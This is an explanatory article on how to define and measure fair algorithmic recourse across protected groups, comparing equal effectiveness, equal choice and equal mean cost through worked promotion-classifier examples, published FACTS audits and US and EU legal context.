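# Fairness definitions for algorithmic recourse: equal effectiveness, equal choice and equal cost across protected groups

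## What is recourse, and why compare it between groups?

Algorithmic recourse is a person's ability to turn an unfavourable automated decision into a favourable one by changing features they can act on. For example, an applicant refused by a lender's software might pay off a credit card, reapply some months later and get the loan. Computer scientists have studied this ability as a property of classifiers since 2019, and almost from the start they have asked whether protected groups, such as women and men or people of different races, have equal recourse. They have proposed several definitions of equal recourse, and the same classifier can be fair to the same people under one definition and unfair under another.

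### A refused promotion

A binary classifier is a rule that assigns every case to one of two classes, one of which is the outcome people want. In *Fairness Aware Counterfactuals for Subgroups*, Kavouras, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2023) explain recourse with the example of a company whose classifier screens employees for promotion. Two of the performance measures it uses are cycle time efficiency, roughly how little time an employee's projects waste, and annual contract value, roughly what those projects bring in per year. If each employee is plotted as a point, with efficiency on one axis and contract value on the other, the decision boundary is the line that separates employees who get the promotion from those who do not.

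Ten employees in the example did not get the promotion, five from each of two racial groups, which Kavouras and colleagues label race 0 and race 1. The members of a protected group who received the unfavourable decision are its rejected group. Most measures of recourse cover only the rejected group, since an employee who got the promotion has no unfavourable decision to reverse.

Suppose that efficiency and contract value both run from 0 to 10, and that the classifier promotes everyone for whom 3 × efficiency + 4 × contract value is at least 50. An employee with an efficiency of 4 and a contract value of 7 scores 12 + 28 = 40, which is 10 short. Her distance from the straight decision boundary is this shortfall divided by the length of the weight vector, √(3² + 4²) = 5, so she is 2 units away. The closest profile that the classifier would have accepted has an efficiency of 5.2 and a contract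 value of 8.6. This profile is her counterfactual explanation. If her record had matched it, she would have been promoted.

A counterfactual explanation describes a destination. An action describes the move, as a set of changes to feature values, and it is effective for a person if the classifier accepts the profile that results. Auditors usually fix a list of actions in advance, the action set, written A. Suppose that the company's list has three entries:

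| Action | New efficiency and contract value | New score | Effective? | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise contract value by 3 | 4 and 10 | 52 | Yes | 3 |
| Raise efficiency by 2 | 6 and 7 | 46 | No | 2 |
| Raise efficiency by 2 and contract value by 1 | 6 and 8 | 50 | Yes | 2.24 |

Kavouras and colleagues define a person's recourse cost as the cost of the cheapest effective action on the list:

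$$\operatorname{rc}(A,x)=\min\{\operatorname{cost}(a,x) : a\in A,\ h(a(x))=1\}$$

Here x is the person's profile, a(x) is the profile after action a, and h equals 1 when the classifier accepts. If no listed action works, the person's cost is a fixed maximum. The employee's recourse cost is 2.24, more than her true distance of 2, because no listed action moves her along the shortest path.

Whether a person has recourse can depend on which actions are on the list. Some features are immutable, such as age, which nobody can lower. Others can be changed, but an auditor would hesitate to recommend the change, and Kavouras and colleagues give divorce as an example. The remaining features are actionable, though people can disagree about which ones qualify. If managers hand out the projects, an employee may have little say over her contract value. If the two actions that change it are removed, she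 has no recourse within the list, although raising her efficiency alone by 3⅓ points would have got her the promotion.

The table also uses distance as its cost function, which measures how much effort an action takes from a given person. Plain distance treats a point of efficiency and a point of contract value as equally hard to gain, which is convenient but probably false. Gupta, Nokhiz and colleagues (2019), in *Equalizing Recourse Across Groups*, allow for this by scaling each feature according to how hard it is to change. If a point of efficiency takes twice the effort of a point of contract value, the employee's combined action has a cost of √(4² + 1²) ≈ 4.12, while raising contract value alone still has a cost of 3. Her lowest-cost action is now to raise contract value alone, and her recourse cost has changed even though the classifier has not.

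### Why the comparison between groups matters

Gupta and colleagues value recourse because it preserves agency. They consider it unjust, however other people fare, for a decision to rest wholly on factors a person cannot change, such as race or gender, because that person can then do nothing about it. They argue separately for equalising recourse between groups, because a lender could offer every refused applicant a path to approval and still discriminate by offering one group worse paths. For example, it might tell one small-business owner to double their net worth and another, from a different demographic group, to take a cheap course in money management.

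The same advice can take some people more effort to follow than others, as Barrainkua, De Toni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden*. If an admissions algorithm tells all rejected students to retake a standardised test, those who can pay for tutoring and several attempts can do so with little difficulty, while students without the money or free time face a much larger task. This is harder to spot than unequal advice, because an auditor who compares only the recommendations would find nothing wrong.

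One objection is that equalising recourse lowers the bar for disadvantaged people. Gupta and colleagues reply that this assumes the bar was set correctly, when its position may itself be evidence of structural disadvantage. That is a fair reply to anyone who takes the existing boundary as neutral, but it does not show that any particular boundary is wrong. Showing that requires knowing which of the refused employees would have done the job well, and distance to the boundary does not measure that.

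The older measures of predictive fairness, which concern the decisions themselves, do partly address who deserves what. A group's acceptance rate is the share of its members who get the favourable decision. Its true positive rate is the share of its qualified members who get it. Statistical parity holds when the groups have equal acceptance rates:

$$P(h(x)=1\mid \text{race }0)=P(h(x)=1\mid \text{race }1)$$

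Equal opportunity holds when the groups have equal true positive rates, which is the same equation restricted to people who are in fact qualified.

Both criteria take everyone's features as fixed and count the resulting decisions. If every rejected employee of race 0 were twice as far from the boundary, no decision would change and both rates would stay the same, but each of those employees would have twice as far to go. In the promotion example, the groups can have equal acceptance rates while the average distance to the boundary among rejected employees is 2 for race 0 and 2.2 for race 1. Gupta and colleagues note that the usual fairness measures apply at the point of decision, while recourse concerns what happens afterwards. The average distance does not measure how many people in each group were rejected.

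### Reasons are a legal right; recourse is not

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused borrower to the reasons for the refusal. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires lenders to send an adverse-action notice that either gives the reasons or tells the borrower of the right to ask for them. A lender can comply by citing insufficient income, without saying how much would have been enough. Neither the Act nor the regulation requires lenders to give refused borrowers a way to reverse the decision, or to make reversing it equally easy for each group.

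The legal doctrine closest to an equality duty of this kind was disparate impact, liability for practices that look neutral but fall harder on a protected class. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed it from Regulation B in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule that took effect on 21 July 2026. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), this is the first time in nearly 50 years that the agency has held that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not authorise such liability, and most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework* (2026) leaves open whether the courts will agree with the agency. The Act covers only credit, so a refused promotion would fall outside it.

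The EU's AI Act lists employment and access to essential services among the high-risk uses in its Annex III, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). Under *Article 86* (European Commission, AI Act Service Desk), a person significantly and adversely affected by a decision based on such a high-risk system can ask the organisation that used it for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The article does not require the organisation to explain how the person could reverse the decision, although Barrainkua and colleagues write that emerging legislation now mandates actionable steps towards a reversal. The article also does not require equality between groups.

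Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, on a plain reading of the text. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed the main duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. That delay covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, whereas Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the amended *Art. 113 AI Act*, as ai-act-law.eu reproduces it, makes no exception for it. It is less clear how much effect the right has before December 2027, because the postponed sections include the rules that classify a system as high-risk. Article 111(2) also exempts systems that were on the market before Chapter III applied, unless their design later changes significantly, so Article 86 may not yet cover much of the software that companies already use.

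Consumer advocates want explanations so that people can challenge decisions they think are wrong, whereas recourse means changing one's own record to satisfy the existing decision rule. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the federation of European consumer organisations, links Article 86 to the right to complain, because a consumer who has an explanation can spot an error or discrimination and take it to an authority. BEUC draws on the EU Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* ruling, which confirmed a right to explanation under data-protection law after an algorithm had rated a woman too unreliable for a phone contract.

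### From single applicants to groups

Technical work on recourse began with individuals. Gupta and colleagues credit Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2019) with introducing and formalising recourse as a desirable property of a classifier. Ustun and colleagues studied linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. They used integer programming, which finds the best combination of discrete options, to search for changes that would flip the decision a person received, and they called a set of such changes a flipset. According to Barrainkua and colleagues, Ustun and colleagues also observed that the average effort needed to reach a favourable decision can differ considerably between sensitive groups.

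Gupta and colleagues turned that observation into a quantity to minimise. They defined a person's recourse as the distance from their profile x to the nearest accepted profile, averaged it over the rejected members of each group, and trained classifiers to predict accurately while keeping the gap between the two averages small. They dropped Ustun, Spangher and Liu's set of permissible actions because they wanted to adjust the whole classifier rather than advise individual applicants. As a result, their distances can depend on changes that no real person could make.

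The average cost, which some authors call "burden", then became the standard group measure. Von Kügelgen and colleagues (2022) instead proposed testing whether the same individual would have faced the same cost if their protected attribute had been different. This test requires a structural causal model, a set of equations for how each feature influences the others. Kavouras and colleagues consider the assumptions behind such models too strong for practical audits.

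Kavouras and colleagues' 2023 paper, which introduced an auditing method called FACTS, returned to comparing groups and widened the choice of measures. A single employee far from the boundary can pull up a whole group's average cost. Averaging individual costs also suits cases where each person picks their own remedy, but not a company that runs one training programme for all its staff. And every average depends on a cost function that somebody had to choose. The paper therefore proposed a family of definitions, some of which compare the cost of reversing refusals in each group, while others need no cost function. The survey by Popoola and Sheppard (2026), *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, lists FACTS among the representative methods for comparing recourse between groups. The simplest FACTS test counts how many of the rejected people in each group could get a different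 answer by using at least one action from a fixed list.

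## Can the same share of each group reverse the decision?

Equal effectiveness holds when the same share of the rejected people in each group can reverse the decision through actions on the auditor's list. "Can" has two readings, and Kavouras and colleagues give a formula for each. The first formula applies when people choose their own actions, and the second applies when an institution chooses a single action for everybody.

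### The share that one action helps

Both formulas build on the effectiveness of a single action a for a group G:

$$\operatorname{eff}(a,G)=\frac{|\{x\in G : h(a(x))=1\}|}{|G|}$$

G contains only rejected people, and the numerator is the number of them the classifier would accept after the action. If an action would reverse the decision for 30 of 120 rejected women, its effectiveness for them is 0.25.

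Kavouras and colleagues computed this for a classifier trained on Adult, a standard dataset of US census records. The classifier predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and a prediction that they do is the favourable outcome. Among rejected salespeople aged 41 to 50, moving to an executive or managerial job would have reversed the decision for 39.74% of the men and 6.94% of the women. No other action on the list did better for either sex, so the gap under the best single action was about 33 percentage points.

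### A free choice or a single programme

Under the micro viewpoint, each person looks through the action set A and picks whatever suits them best. Micro-effectiveness is the share of the group for whom at least one action works:

$$\operatorname{aeff}_{\mu}(A,G)=\frac{|\{x\in G : \exists a\in A,\ h(a(x))=1\}|}{|G|}$$

This fits refused loan applicants, who each find their own way back and bear the effort themselves. Under the macro viewpoint, an institution applies one action to the whole group, as when an employer runs a training course or a government cuts a tax. The institution then bears the cost. Macro-effectiveness is the largest share that any single action helps:

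$$\operatorname{aeff}_{M}(A,G)=\max_{a\in A}\operatorname{eff}(a,G)$$

Equal effectiveness requires the chosen measure, micro- or macro-effectiveness, to be the same for the rejected members of both groups. Macro-effectiveness can never exceed micro-effectiveness, because everyone helped by the best single action has at least one action that works. It can be much lower. If ten actions each work for a different tenth of a group, the group's micro-effectiveness is 1 and its macro-effectiveness is 0.1.

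Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Recourse for All*, use the same formulas under the names individual-effectiveness and group-effectiveness. Despite its name, individual-effectiveness is still a share of a group and does not guarantee that similar people have similar options. They also replace exact equality with a tolerance, set at 10 percentage points in their experiments. Some tolerance is unavoidable in small groups. If one group has three rejected members and the other has four, their shares can match only at 0 and at 1.

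### Two groups that need different programmes

The promotion classifier from the previous section accepts anyone whose score, 3 × efficiency + 4 × contract value, is at least 50. Suppose it has rejected six employees, three of each race, and the company can offer two actions. Training raises an employee's efficiency to 8, and bigger projects raise their contract value to 8. Scores that earn the promotion are in bold.

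| Employee | Race | Efficiency and contract value | Score now | After training | After bigger projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 7 and 4 | 37 | 40 | **53** |
| B | 0 | 6 and 5 | 38 | 44 | **50** |
| C | 0 | 3 and 5 | 29 | 44 | 41 |
| D | 1 | 2 and 7 | 34 | **52** | 38 |
| E | 1 | 4 and 7 | 40 | **52** | 44 |
| F | 1 | 5 and 4 | 31 | 40 | 47 |

Employees A and B are efficient but have small projects, so only bigger projects help them. D and E already have valuable projects, so only training helps them. In each race, two of the three employees have an action that works, so micro-effectiveness is ⅔ for both. The best single action for each race also helps two of its three employees, so macro-effectiveness is ⅔ for both. The classifier passes both versions of the test. But if the company can afford only one programme, either choice will help two thirds of one race and nobody in the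 other.

The macro formula misses this because it takes the maximum separately for each group. The best action for race 0 is bigger projects and the best for race 1 is training, so the formula compares shares that come from different actions.

Kavouras and colleagues introduce the macro viewpoint with such a case, an action that works for two thirds of one race and nobody of the other. They compare it to a productivity training programme and conclude that it would perpetuate the existing burden on the race it fails to help. That conclusion is sound, but it comes from comparing eff(a,G) across the groups for a single action. Macro equal effectiveness would still be satisfied if the neglected group had an equally effective action of its own.

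An auditor who cares about a shared programme can compute a different quantity, the largest share that one action reaches in both groups at once:

$$\max_{a\in A}\ \min\{\operatorname{eff}(a,G_0),\ \operatorname{eff}(a,G_1)\}$$

For the six employees this is 0. Ezzeddine and colleagues make the same slip between words and formula. They describe their group scenario as a search for a single action that serves both groups, but their equation allows a different action for each group.

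### Does the measure really need no cost function?

Kavouras and colleagues call equal effectiveness "cost-oblivious". This is appealing because nobody can say with confidence whether working a longer week is harder than changing occupation. They also warn that a malicious specialist could manipulate a cost function to conceal bias, and describe cost-oblivious rules as "immune to user influence".

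The final version of their paper also states an assumption that the preprint left out: all the actions in A are equivalent, and any action costs the same for everyone in the group. This is still a simple cost function, in which every action in A has the same cost and every action outside A has, in effect, a prohibitive one. The auditor no longer has to assign a cost to each action but still has to decide which actions belong in A, by judging what is feasible and what is decent to ask.

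This judgement matters in their own audits. When their method uses costs, it gives a change of marital status in the Adult data a weight of 5 and a change of age a weight of 10, against 1 for capital gains. Equal effectiveness ignores those weights, so marrying counts the same as a change in capital gains. In the published output, the action for never-married white women aged 41 to 50 who lived outside a family is to marry, which works for 70.49% of them. Actions in an audit of advertising data include becoming a parent and being Christian. For the women among the salespeople, one option is to pass the age of 50, which works for 6.94% of them, the same share as moving into management.

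These outputs can be defended as diagnosis. If marriage reverses the prediction, the auditor learns that the classifier favors married applicants, which is worth knowing even though no lender should advise an applicant to marry. But the resulting share then measures the classifier's sensitivity rather than how many people could reverse the decision by doing something they might reasonably do.

At least one action in the published output is impossible, because it requires divorced people to become "never married". Among divorced part-time workers in the United States, making that change and working longer hours would get 15.15% of the white group the favourable prediction. This action happened not to decide the verdict, because marrying and working the longest hours would have helped slightly more of that group, 16.16%.

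### How the list decides the verdict

Adding an action to the list can never lower a group's effectiveness, because everyone who had a working action still has it. The gap between groups can move either way, since the new action may help one group more than the other. The six employees show this when the list changes and nothing else does:

| Actions on the list | Micro-effectiveness, race 0 and race 1 | Macro-effectiveness, race 0 and race 1 |
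|---|---|---|
| Training | 0 and ⅔ | 0 and ⅔ |
| Training; bigger projects | ⅔ and ⅔ | ⅔ and ⅔ |
| Training; bigger projects; intensive training | 1 and ⅔ | ⅔ and ⅔ |
| Training; bigger projects; both together | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

If the auditor removes bigger projects because managers, not employees, decide who gets them, only the first row remains. A gap of 67 points then appears, although the classifier and the staff have not changed.

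In the third row, the auditor adds intensive training, which raises efficiency to 10. C now reaches a score of exactly 50, so everyone of race 0 has an action that works. F reaches only 46 and still has none. The micro test shows a gap of 33 points against race 1, while the macro test still shows equality. Adding intensive training therefore makes the classifier fail the micro test, even though it gives the company its first single programme that would promote two thirds of each race, since it works for B, C, D and E.

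The divorced part-time workers are a real case of the same dependence. Kavouras and colleagues list six actions for them, all involving marital status. None of the six helps any non-white member of the subgroup, so the gap is 16 points. If an auditor excluded such actions because marital status is a private matter, without replacing them, both shares would be zero and the gap would disappear.

In lending data, the share of refused applicants who appear able to reverse the decision can depend on which constraints the search includes. Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction without Preclusion*, studied a classifier trained on applications for home-equity credit and measured how many of the people it refused had an action that would reverse the refusal. With only basic limits, such as not changing fixed features, a standard search method returned an action for 99.9% of them.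 When some features could move in one direction only, the figure fell to 85.9%. Kothari and colleagues then added constraints that link features to each other and checked every profile that each person could reach. Only 77.8% had an action that worked. A search that ignores links between features can recommend impossible changes, such as adding three years to an applicant's account history without making her three years older.

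Kothari and colleagues did not split these figures by protected group, so the figures show how much a single share can change, but not whether the gap between groups would change too. The gap will change if the constraints restrict one group more than the other.

Kothari and colleagues advise starting with constraints that nobody disputes, such as physical limits, and falling back on "consensus constraints" when the people involved disagree about the rest. A list of actions built this way ignores the obstacles that particular people face, so it may include actions they cannot take. If the list contains no action that works for someone, that person has no recourse under any stricter list either. If it does contain one, the person may still be unable to take it, so Kothari and colleagues conclude that such audits can flag a harmful model but cannot certify a safe one. Comparing groups is harder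 still, because care duties or lack of money may rule out a listed action for more people in one group than in the other. A stricter list could therefore open a gap between groups that had seemed equal, or close a gap that had appeared.

*Responsiveness Verification* (Cheon, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) addresses disagreement about what people can do by recomputing the result under every candidate set of constraints, to see whether a harm appears under all of them or only some. A second procedure relaxes one constraint at a time and measures how much the result changes, to find the constraint driving it. The paper's own measure is the probability that a feasible action works for a given person, but both procedures also apply to gaps between groups. For the six employees, the rule that nobody can choose their projects explains the whole 67-point gap, so an auditor who reports this gives the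 company a finding it can act on.

### Equality at zero and at 100%

Equal effectiveness requires only that the same share of each group can reverse the decision, however small that share is. A classifier passes if 80% of each group can reverse the decision, and also if nobody can. Kavouras and colleagues report a case close to the second. They audited XGBoost, a classifier built from many decision trees, on never-married white people aged 41 to 50. The test required an action to work for 70% of a group. No action did so for either the men or the women, and the printed result was "No bias".

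The share of refused people who have no recourse can differ a great deal between classifiers that perform about equally well. In the home-equity data, Kothari and colleagues found that this share was 22.3% for an XGBoost model and 31.3% for a random forest of nearly the same accuracy. If each model left equal shares of refused women and men without recourse, the two would be equally fair under equal effectiveness. An auditor therefore needs to publish each group's share along with the gap between them.

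A search can also miss recourse that exists. DiCE, a widely used tool, found no action for 42.7% of the people whom the XGBoost model refused, although one existed for about half of them. If such misses were more common in one group, they would look like a gap in recourse between groups.

Equal effectiveness can also be undefined, as a small example from Kothari and colleagues shows. A classifier predicts loan repayment from two facts, whether a person has applied before and whether they are 60 or older, and the most accurate version refuses only people for whom both are true. Neither fact can be undone, so none of the 42 people it refuses can reverse the decision, including 15 who would have repaid. If an auditor compares people over and under 60, the younger group has no rejected members, so its effectiveness is zero divided by zero. The test therefore gives no result, even though the classifier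 permanently shuts out some older applicants and no younger ones.

Equal effectiveness can be just as uninformative when recourse succeeds for everyone. Cavus and Yardimci (2026), in *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?*, used three search methods to generate recourse for rejected people in five datasets, most of them on credit. For every rejected person in every group, they found a profile that the classifier would accept without changing the protected attribute. This is unsurprising with such a wide search, since one of the methods proposes the profile of the most similar person with a favourable outcome. Micro-effectiveness was 100% for every group, so the classifiers passed the micro test. But on a Taiwanese credit dataset, women refused by a logistic regression model had to change 0.78 more features on average than refused men did.

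## Do the groups have as many workable options?

Two groups can have equal effectiveness even if one has a single action that works and the other has ten. Equal choice for recourse compares the number of options instead. Under this definition, which Kavouras and colleagues introduced alongside equal effectiveness, a classifier is fair if both groups have the same number of actions that each work for at least a share φ of the group:

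$$|\{a\in A : \operatorname{eff}(a,G_0)\ge\varphi\}|=|\{a\in A : \operatorname{eff}(a,G_1)\ge\varphi\}|$$

The effectiveness threshold φ applies to each action separately, although auditors also use φ as a target share when they compare costs. At φ = 0.7, an action that reverses the decision for 71% of a group counts as an option for that group, but one that works for 69% does not. The counted actions can differ between groups. In the promotion example with six employees, each race has one action that works for two thirds of its members, so equal choice holds at φ = 0.6 even though the two races need different programmes.

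### Why count options?

Kavouras and colleagues recommend equal choice where assigning costs to actions would be cumbersome, dangerous or unethical. Their example is two employees whom a classifier has refused a promotion. One available action mostly raises contract value and the other mostly raises efficiency. The first employee would succeed only with the contract-value action, while her colleague would succeed with either. If the contract-value action costs less, both face the same cost, but if the efficiency action costs less, the colleague faces a lower one. In either case the first employee has one option and the colleague has two, so comparing the number of options doesn't require deciding which action costs less.

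Having several routes may also be useful regardless of how much effort each takes. Laugel, Jeyasothy and colleagues (2023), in *Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations*, review methods that give a person several explanations of a decision. A method that returns a single best explanation must combine conflicting criteria, such as changing few features and staying close to the person's current profile, and its designers seldom justify how they combine them. People's needs also differ, and designers usually do not know them. Ezzeddine and colleagues, who trained a recourse generator to satisfy equal choice, add that no group should be left with only one action that is hard to carry out. Someone who cannot work longer hours may still be able to retrain, but a second route helps in this way only if it requires something different from the first.

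Equal choice exists only in the macro viewpoint, because its threshold φ is a share of a group. For a single person, an action either works or does not, so there is no share to compare with φ. Two software toolkits, AIF360 and humancompatible-explain's *FACTS*, support the test only in its macro form.

A count for individuals is still possible. Avksientieva (2025), in *REACT*, a master's thesis on an auditing tool of that name, counts the options each person has and looks for subgroups whose average is unusual. If everyone chooses from the same list, this average is the sum of the actions' effectiveness:

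$$\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{x\in G}|\{a\in A : h(a(x))=1\}|=\sum_{a\in A}\operatorname{eff}(a,G)$$

Each side is the average number of actions that work for a person in that group. This requires no threshold.

### How the threshold picks the disadvantaged group

Suppose that an auditor's list has four actions with the following effectiveness:

| Action | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
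| 2 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.20 |

At φ = 0.7, group 0 has two sufficient actions and group 1 has three, so group 0 is worse off. At φ = 0.5 the counts are four and three, and group 1 is worse off. Other thresholds give other verdicts:

| φ | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options for group 0 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Options for group 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
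| Group with fewer | Neither | Group 1 | Neither | Group 0 | Neither | Group 1 |

The average number of options per person is 2.70 in group 0 and 2.47 in group 1, which puts group 1 at a disadvantage.

φ has no agreed value. Kavouras and colleagues used 0.3 and 0.7 and write that they chose both arbitrarily. Ezzeddine and colleagues used 0.6, Avksientieva used 0.2 when she ran the FACTS test for comparison, and AIF360 uses 0.5 by default. In the FACTS audit of the Adult census data by sex, two subgroups tied as the most unfair at φ = 0.3, but both fell to the bottom of the ranking at φ = 0.7.

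A threshold also discards the size of a gap. Among the salespeople in the previous section, at φ = 0.3 the men have one option, moving into management (39.74% effectiveness), and the women have none, although Kavouras and colleagues' summary table lists the subgroup as fair. At φ = 0.4 neither sex has an option, so the count no longer reflects the 33-point gap between them.

### The clerical workers

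At φ = 0.7, one of the subgroups that tied for first place in the same audit consists of white, married clerical workers with full-time jobs in the private sector. The men have eight sufficient actions and the women have two, so the unfairness score is 6 against women. The published list confirms this count:

| Action | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Self-employment, overtime, management | 80.00% | 74.51% |
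| Self-employment, longest hours, management | 70.00% | 74.51% |
| Self-employment, overtime, sales | 70.00% | Below 70% |
| Self-employment, management | 70.00% | Below 70% |
| Overtime, management | 70.00% | Below 70% |
| Longest hours, management | 70.00% | Below 70% |
| Overtime, professional job | 70.00% | Below 70% |
| Longest hours, professional job | 70.00% | Below 70% |

Seven of the men's eight actions are exactly at the threshold. Raising φ to 0.72 rules out all seven, leaving men with one option and women with two, so the classifier becomes unfair to men, with a score of 1. At φ = 0.75 women lose both of their options while men keep one, so the classifier is again unfair to women. Above 0.80 neither sex has any options, and the classifier counts as fair.

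The score of 6 is therefore sensitive to small changes in the data. If each of those seven actions had failed for one more man, the men's count at φ = 0.7 would have fallen from eight to one. The score also doesn't measure how far the women fall short on the other six actions, which might each work for 69% of them or for none. The success rates of the best action for each sex differ by 5.5 percentage points.

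### Eight options for the same men

The men's eight options also help mostly the same people. Kavouras and colleagues audited a logistic regression, and each action in their audit changes only features that define the subgroup. All members start from the same values of those features, and the model is linear, so an action changes everyone's score by the same amount. Anyone who passes after a small increase would also pass after a larger one, so two actions with the same effectiveness in a group must help exactly the same people. The seven actions at 70.00% therefore all help the same men, who can choose among all eight. Another 10% of the men have only one option, and the remaining 20% have none.

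Each sex needs some minimum increase in the classifier's score before 70% of its members pass, and its count is the number of listed actions that provide at least that increase. The score of 6 is therefore the number of listed actions that are large enough for the men but too small for the women. If the auditor had listed only one such action, the score would have been 1 for the same classifier and the same people.

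How finely the auditor divides a feature has a similar effect. The audit sorted weekly hours into five bands, and two of them, overtime and the longest hours, give the men three pairs of nearly identical options. Kavouras and colleagues advise fairly fine bands for actions, because a longer list of actions gives a better estimate of how many people can reverse the decision at each cost. But when the auditor is testing for equal choice, finer bands can add options that differ only by a few hours of work.

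Near-duplicate options can still be informative. In another comparison at φ = 0.7, of divorced people without capital gains, Kavouras and colleagues report three options for every racial group except Black people, who have one. Every option is to marry and have a capital gain of $7,298, $7,688 or $15,024. Only the largest of these gains works for 70% of the Black group, so that group needs about twice the gain that most of the others need. Counting options shows this difference only as two missing options. The count is also one too high for the group labelled "Other", whose third option works for only 69.23%.

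The count also includes options that people would refuse or could never take. Kavouras and colleagues also audited COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants in the United States. In one subgroup, defendants charged with misdemeanours who have more than ten prior offences, white defendants have seven options at φ = 0.7 and Black defendants have four. Three of the white defendants' options include having the charge raised to a felony. All seven require them to have five prior offences or fewer, which is impossible.

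### Removing the duplicates

The obvious remedy is to delete redundant options before counting. In REACT, Avksientieva drops one of a person's options if another asks for no more change on any feature. Raising your salary by 10% and cutting your debt by 20% is redundant if the raise alone is enough. Raising your salary by 5% and cutting your debt by 5% is not redundant, because it asks for a smaller raise in exchange for cutting debt. The rule assumes that more change in a known direction is always harder. Avksientieva notes that this fails for a feature like body weight, where both gaining and losing can be a burden.

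Her rule has mixed results on four of the published FACTS lists, if having fewer prior offences counts as the harder change:

| Subgroup | φ | Published options | Options left after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerical workers | 0.7 | Men 8, women 2 | Men 4, women 1 |
| Never-married private-sector employees aged 35 to 41 | 0.3 | White 13, non-white 3 | White 1, non-white 2 |
| Defendants with long records | 0.7 | White 7, Black 4 | White 1, Black 2 |
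| Childless homeowners aged 55 to 64, in advertising data | 0.7 | Men 10, women 6 | Men 5, women 1 |

(The published list for the never-married white employees has 14 entries, but one action appears twice.)

Pruning works as intended for the homeowners. Five of the women's six options add a religion, an income band or both to the sixth, which is to give up the home and become a parent. That action alone works for all the women.

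Pruning reverses which group of never-married employees has more options. Marrying is enough for 40% of the white group, so every longer action on their list is redundant and they are left with one option. Marrying alone does not reach 30% of the non-white group. Their two options are to marry and have a large capital gain, or to marry, take a federal job and be in their forties. Anyone measuring fairness by the pruned counts would conclude that the white group is worse off, even though its one option requires less. The defendants' counts reverse for the same reason.

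Pruning longer versions of an action also discards useful options when it is applied to groups. Every option on one person's list already works for that person, so a longer version adds nothing, but in a group the longer version can work for more people. Marrying works for 40% of the white employees, while marrying and having a capital gain of $15,024 works for 99.43%.

An auditor can sometimes avoid counting options by checking whether one group's list contains the other's. In all four subgroups, every option on the shorter published list also appears on the longer one. Duplicate options don't affect this comparison, though it still depends on φ. One list always contains the other when the classifier is linear and the actions change only shared starting values, because each action then raises both groups' scores equally. With other classifiers, each group may have options that the other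 lacks. In the four-action example, action 4 is sufficient only for group 0 at φ = 0.9, while at φ = 0.72 group 1 has three sufficient actions and group 0 has only action 4.

The available software does little to remove duplicate actions. AIF360's "remove-contained" filter hides redundant subgroups but leaves redundant actions in place. Another filter shows only the lowest-cost actions for each subgroup, which requires the cost function that equal choice was meant to avoid.

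An auditor could replace the count with a diversity measure, which scores how different the options are. DiCE, for example, can generate explanations using a mathematical model that favours widely spread sets of points (Avksientieva). But Laugel and colleagues found numerous definitions of diversity, some of which conflict, and the methods they review are designed for one person at a time, not for comparing groups. The auditor would also have to decide how far apart two options are, for instance whether a managerial job is closer to a professional job than overtime is to self-employment. This judgement concerns the same features as deciding what each change costs, and is just as open to dispute.

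## Does reversing the decision cost each group the same?

An auditor who is willing to put a number on every change can compare costs directly. There are several ways to do this, and they can disagree about the same ten people. Suppose that, in the promotion example from Kavouras and colleagues, the cheapest action that would reverse each refusal has the following cost, with race 0 as group 0 and race 1 as group 1:

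| Group | Recourse costs | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 2, 3, 3 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 2, 6 | 2.2 |

The ten individual figures are illustrative. They reproduce the averages and shares in the original example.

### The average cost

The oldest definition compares averages. A group's mean recourse cost is the sum of its members' recourse costs divided by their number:

$$\overline{\operatorname{rc}}(A,G)=\frac{\sum_{x\in G}\operatorname{rc}(A,x)}{|G|}$$

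Equal mean recourse holds when this average is the same for both groups. Group 1 has the higher average, so it is worse off. Gupta and colleagues allowed the averages to differ by a small tolerance ε. The promotion classifier would pass with ε = 0.25 but fail with ε = 0.1.

The same average appears elsewhere under other names. *CERTIFAI* (2019), which describes a tool for explaining and auditing classifiers, calls it "burden". In its audit of the Adult census data, burden was higher for Black people and for the racial group labelled "Other" than for the remaining groups. Raimondi, Lawrence and Chockler (2022), in *Equality of Effort via Algorithmic Recourse*, compare the average minimal cost of reversing a decision and call the property equality of effort.

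On the promotion classifier, group 1 has the higher average cost because of one employee. If you rank each group from lowest cost to highest and compare the lists person by person, the first two pairs tie, group 1 has the lower cost in the next two, and group 0 has the lower cost only in the last. If the group 1 employee with a cost of 6 had a cost of 5, the averages would be equal. If she had a cost of 4, group 0 would have the higher average.

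Kavouras and colleagues treat this sensitivity as a weakness of the average. It can also be a strength, because the employee with a cost of 6 faces a large obstacle and is not a measurement error. The total cost is 11 for group 1 and 10 for group 0. The average suits an auditor who cares about total effort, but it is a poor guide to how most members of a group fare.

A more serious problem is that a classifier can lower a group's average by refusing more of its members. Suppose the company tightens its rule for group 1 only and refuses two more people, who each fall 0.1 short of the boundary. The group's average drops from 2.2 to 11.2 ÷ 7 = 1.6, which is below group 0's, even though the only change in promotions is that two people lost theirs.

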